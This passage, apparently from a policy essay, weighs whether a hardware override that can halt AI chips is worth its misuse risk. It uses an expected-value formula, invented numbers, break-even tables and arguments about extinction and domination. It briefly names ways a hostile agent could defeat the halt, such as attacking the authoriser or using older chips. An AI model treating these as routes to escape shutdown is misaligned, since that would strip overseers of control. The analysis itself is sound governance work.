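One way to compare the two dangers is to estimate the average yearly cost of each. The override is worth having if

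**a × f × r × L > m × H + S**

The left side is the benefit:

- *a* is the yearly chance of an emergency.
- *f* is the chance that all the other defences fail in it.
- *r* is the chance that the halt then works.
- *L* is the loss that a successful halt averts.

On the right, *m* is the yearly chance that someone misuses the switch, by mistake or after hijacking it, and *H* is the resulting damage. *S* is the standing cost of the override, including extra circuits, licence servers and staff.

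Suppose, with invented values, that *a* is 1%, *f* is 10%, *r* is 20% and *L* is $10 trillion. The benefit is $2 billion a year. If *m* is 0.5% and *H* is $500 billion, misuse costs $2.5 billion a year on average. The override therefore loses $0.5 billion a year, even before counting *S*.

The table gives the point at which the override would break even if only one value changed.

| Value | Assumed | Break-even if *S* is zero | Break-even if *S* is $1 billion a year |
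|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, chance of an emergency | 1% | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| *f*, other defences fail | 10% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| *r*, halt works | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| *L*, loss averted | $10 trillion | $12.5 trillion | $17.5 trillion |
| *m*, chance of misuse | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| *H*, damage from misuse | $500 billion | $400 billion | $200 billion |

These changes are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the values. If *a*, *f* and *r* are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, the benefit could be anywhere from $74 million to $54 billion a year. With the same uncertainty in *m* and *H*, the cost of misuse could be between about $280 million and $22.5 billion. Someone who already favours or opposes an override can therefore find defensible numbers to support that view.

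Experience won't provide the missing numbers soon. Ten years without misuse would be reassuring, but an authoriser with a 26% yearly chance of misuse would still have a one-in-twenty chance of going that long without any. Ruling out a yearly chance above 0.5% with 95% confidence would take about 600 years without misuse. The shutdowns of trains, modems and computers can't be used to estimate a rate either, because nobody has counted all the systems that could have failed in the same way but didn't.

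*S* alone could cancel out the benefit. If makers sold $400 billion of accelerators a year and the override raised their price by 0.5%, buyers would pay an extra $2 billion, which equals the entire benefit. *S* should also include sales lost to foreign chips without an override, and the cost to owners who give in to a threat. *m* doesn't include that cost because a successful threat involves no halt.

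The test is more useful for comparing an override with other ways to spend the money. Without an override, the expected loss from emergencies that defeat every defence is *a* × *f* × *L*, or $10 billion a year. An override that works in 20% of them saves $2 billion a year. Better patching and monitoring would save the same amount by reducing *f* from 10% to 8%, and nobody could misuse them to stop other people's chips. They would also make the override worth less, because it would have fewer emergencies to stop.

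Supporters might respond that governments can do both, and that *f* may rise sharply once anyone can download a model able to break into hardened networks. If *f* were 50% and the other values stayed the same, the override's benefit would be $10 billion a year.

### How the values depend on one another

Multiplying *f* by *r* is safe only if *r* is the chance that the halt works in emergencies where all other defences have failed. Those emergencies are likely to involve the most skilled agents and owners. Suppose the halt works in only 2% of them, but in 22% of the rest. Its average success rate is still 20%, but the benefit falls from $2 billion to $200 million.

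Supporters can answer that the lock fails for different reasons from the other defences. An agent that is very good at breaking into computers still can't rewire the transistors it runs on. The other defences may also have failed for reasons unrelated to skill, such as the owner's government refusing to help. Opponents reply that the owner can avoid the lock by using an older chip, and that a skilled agent can attack the authoriser instead. If the authoriser's key were stolen, *r* would be zero against everyone who got a licence from the thief.

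*r* and *m* also both depend on how readily officials act. Suppose officials face a false alarm in 5% of years and order a general halt in a tenth of those cases. These mistakes alone would make *m* 0.5%. Emergencies that defeat every other defence occur in only 0.1% of years, so officials would order five mistaken halts for each necessary one. Demanding more proof would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also delay action in real emergencies, which lowers *r*.

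The basic test also leaves out the damage from justified halts. A general halt would stop the same hospitals and businesses whether or not it was justified. If officials ordered one in every emergency that defeated the other defences, the damage would average *a* × *f* × *H*, or $0.5 billion a year. That doubles the override's yearly shortfall to $1 billion. Because even a justified halt does this damage, one with a 20% chance of success is worth ordering only if it could avert more than $2.5 trillion of losses.

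Misusing a targeted halt would do far less damage than misusing a general one. If officials wrongly halted one business every year at a cost of $50 million, that would be a fiftieth of the assumed cost of misused general halts. Supporters of a default-off design still can't count only targeted halts, because an authoriser able to refuse one owner can refuse all of them.

### Growing dependence on agents

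*H* and *L* will probably both rise as people hand more work to AI agents, because a wrongful halt would stop more businesses and a hostile agent would have more systems to attack. If both doubled, the benefit would be $4 billion and the cost of misuse $5 billion, so the override would still cost more than it saved.

With the other values fixed and *S* at zero, the override is worthwhile only if the damage from misuse is less than 4% of the loss the override could avert. In the invented figures, this ratio is 5%. Opponents expect it to rise as people forget how to manage without agents. Supporters expect it to fall because agents will grow more dangerous and hospitals and utilities can prepare for a halt by keeping exempt chips or manual procedures.

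Exempt chips would reduce *H* in an accident but could make deliberate misuse worse, because people planning a coup would want to control them. A single figure for *H* does not show this difference. Because the chips last for years, a legislator should use the dependence expected late in their lives rather than on the day the law passes.

### Losses too large for the sum

Some supporters worry mainly about human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use to assess safety rules, then *L* is $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations. If an agent that threatens extinction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing each year, then with *f* at 10% and *r* at 20%, the override is worth $160 billion a year, far more than the assumed cost of misuse. If the chance is 1 in 100 million, the override is worth $16 million a year.

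Nobody can tell from experience which of those two chances is correct, yet the result depends on which one is used. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging: a stranger can win any argument about expected value by promising or threatening something enormous, however unlikely. Opponents of an override can fairly refuse to give up a lasting freedom on the basis of a guessed probability.

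A misused switch could also cause an enormous loss. It could help a small group take permanent control of a country with nuclear weapons, or disable that country's defences in a war. If the worst results of misuse are as bad as extinction, only the chances of each matter. If the yearly chance of a threat to human survival is 1 in 10,000, the override has a 2 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe each year. If *m* is 0.5% and one misuse in 1,000 ends in catastrophe, the override has a 5 in a million chance of causing one. If only one misuse in 5,000 does, that chance falls to 1 in a million, and the override is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

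Supporters can reasonably reply that a dictatorship can eventually fall, while extinction is permanent. Even a small chance of extinction can be worth guarding against, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. But insurers can estimate the risk of fire from how many houses burn down each year, and there is no comparable record for extinction caused by AI.

### When misuse never happens

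If *m* were zero, any override whose benefit exceeded its ongoing drawbacks would pass the test. People who accept Pettit's account of domination would still object, because owners would be at the authoriser's mercy even if the authoriser never harmed them.

Supporters could try to include this in *S*. If 100 million owners would each pay $20 a year to be free of the switch, its cost would be $2 billion a year, as large as the assumed benefit. Pettit's followers would distrust a survey that asked owners for this figure, because people who have grown used to a master may ask for very little to put up with one, and would ask for less as their dependence became normal.

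Opponents can instead treat accountability as a condition that an override must meet before anyone weighs its benefits against its harms. Most people treat some other rights this way, and wouldn't let the police search homes without warrants merely because the benefits outweighed the harm. Supporters answer that even these rights have exceptions for emergencies, such as entering a house to save someone's life. But that exception doesn't give an officer the means to enter every other house, whereas an override would give whoever controls it power over every machine that has one.
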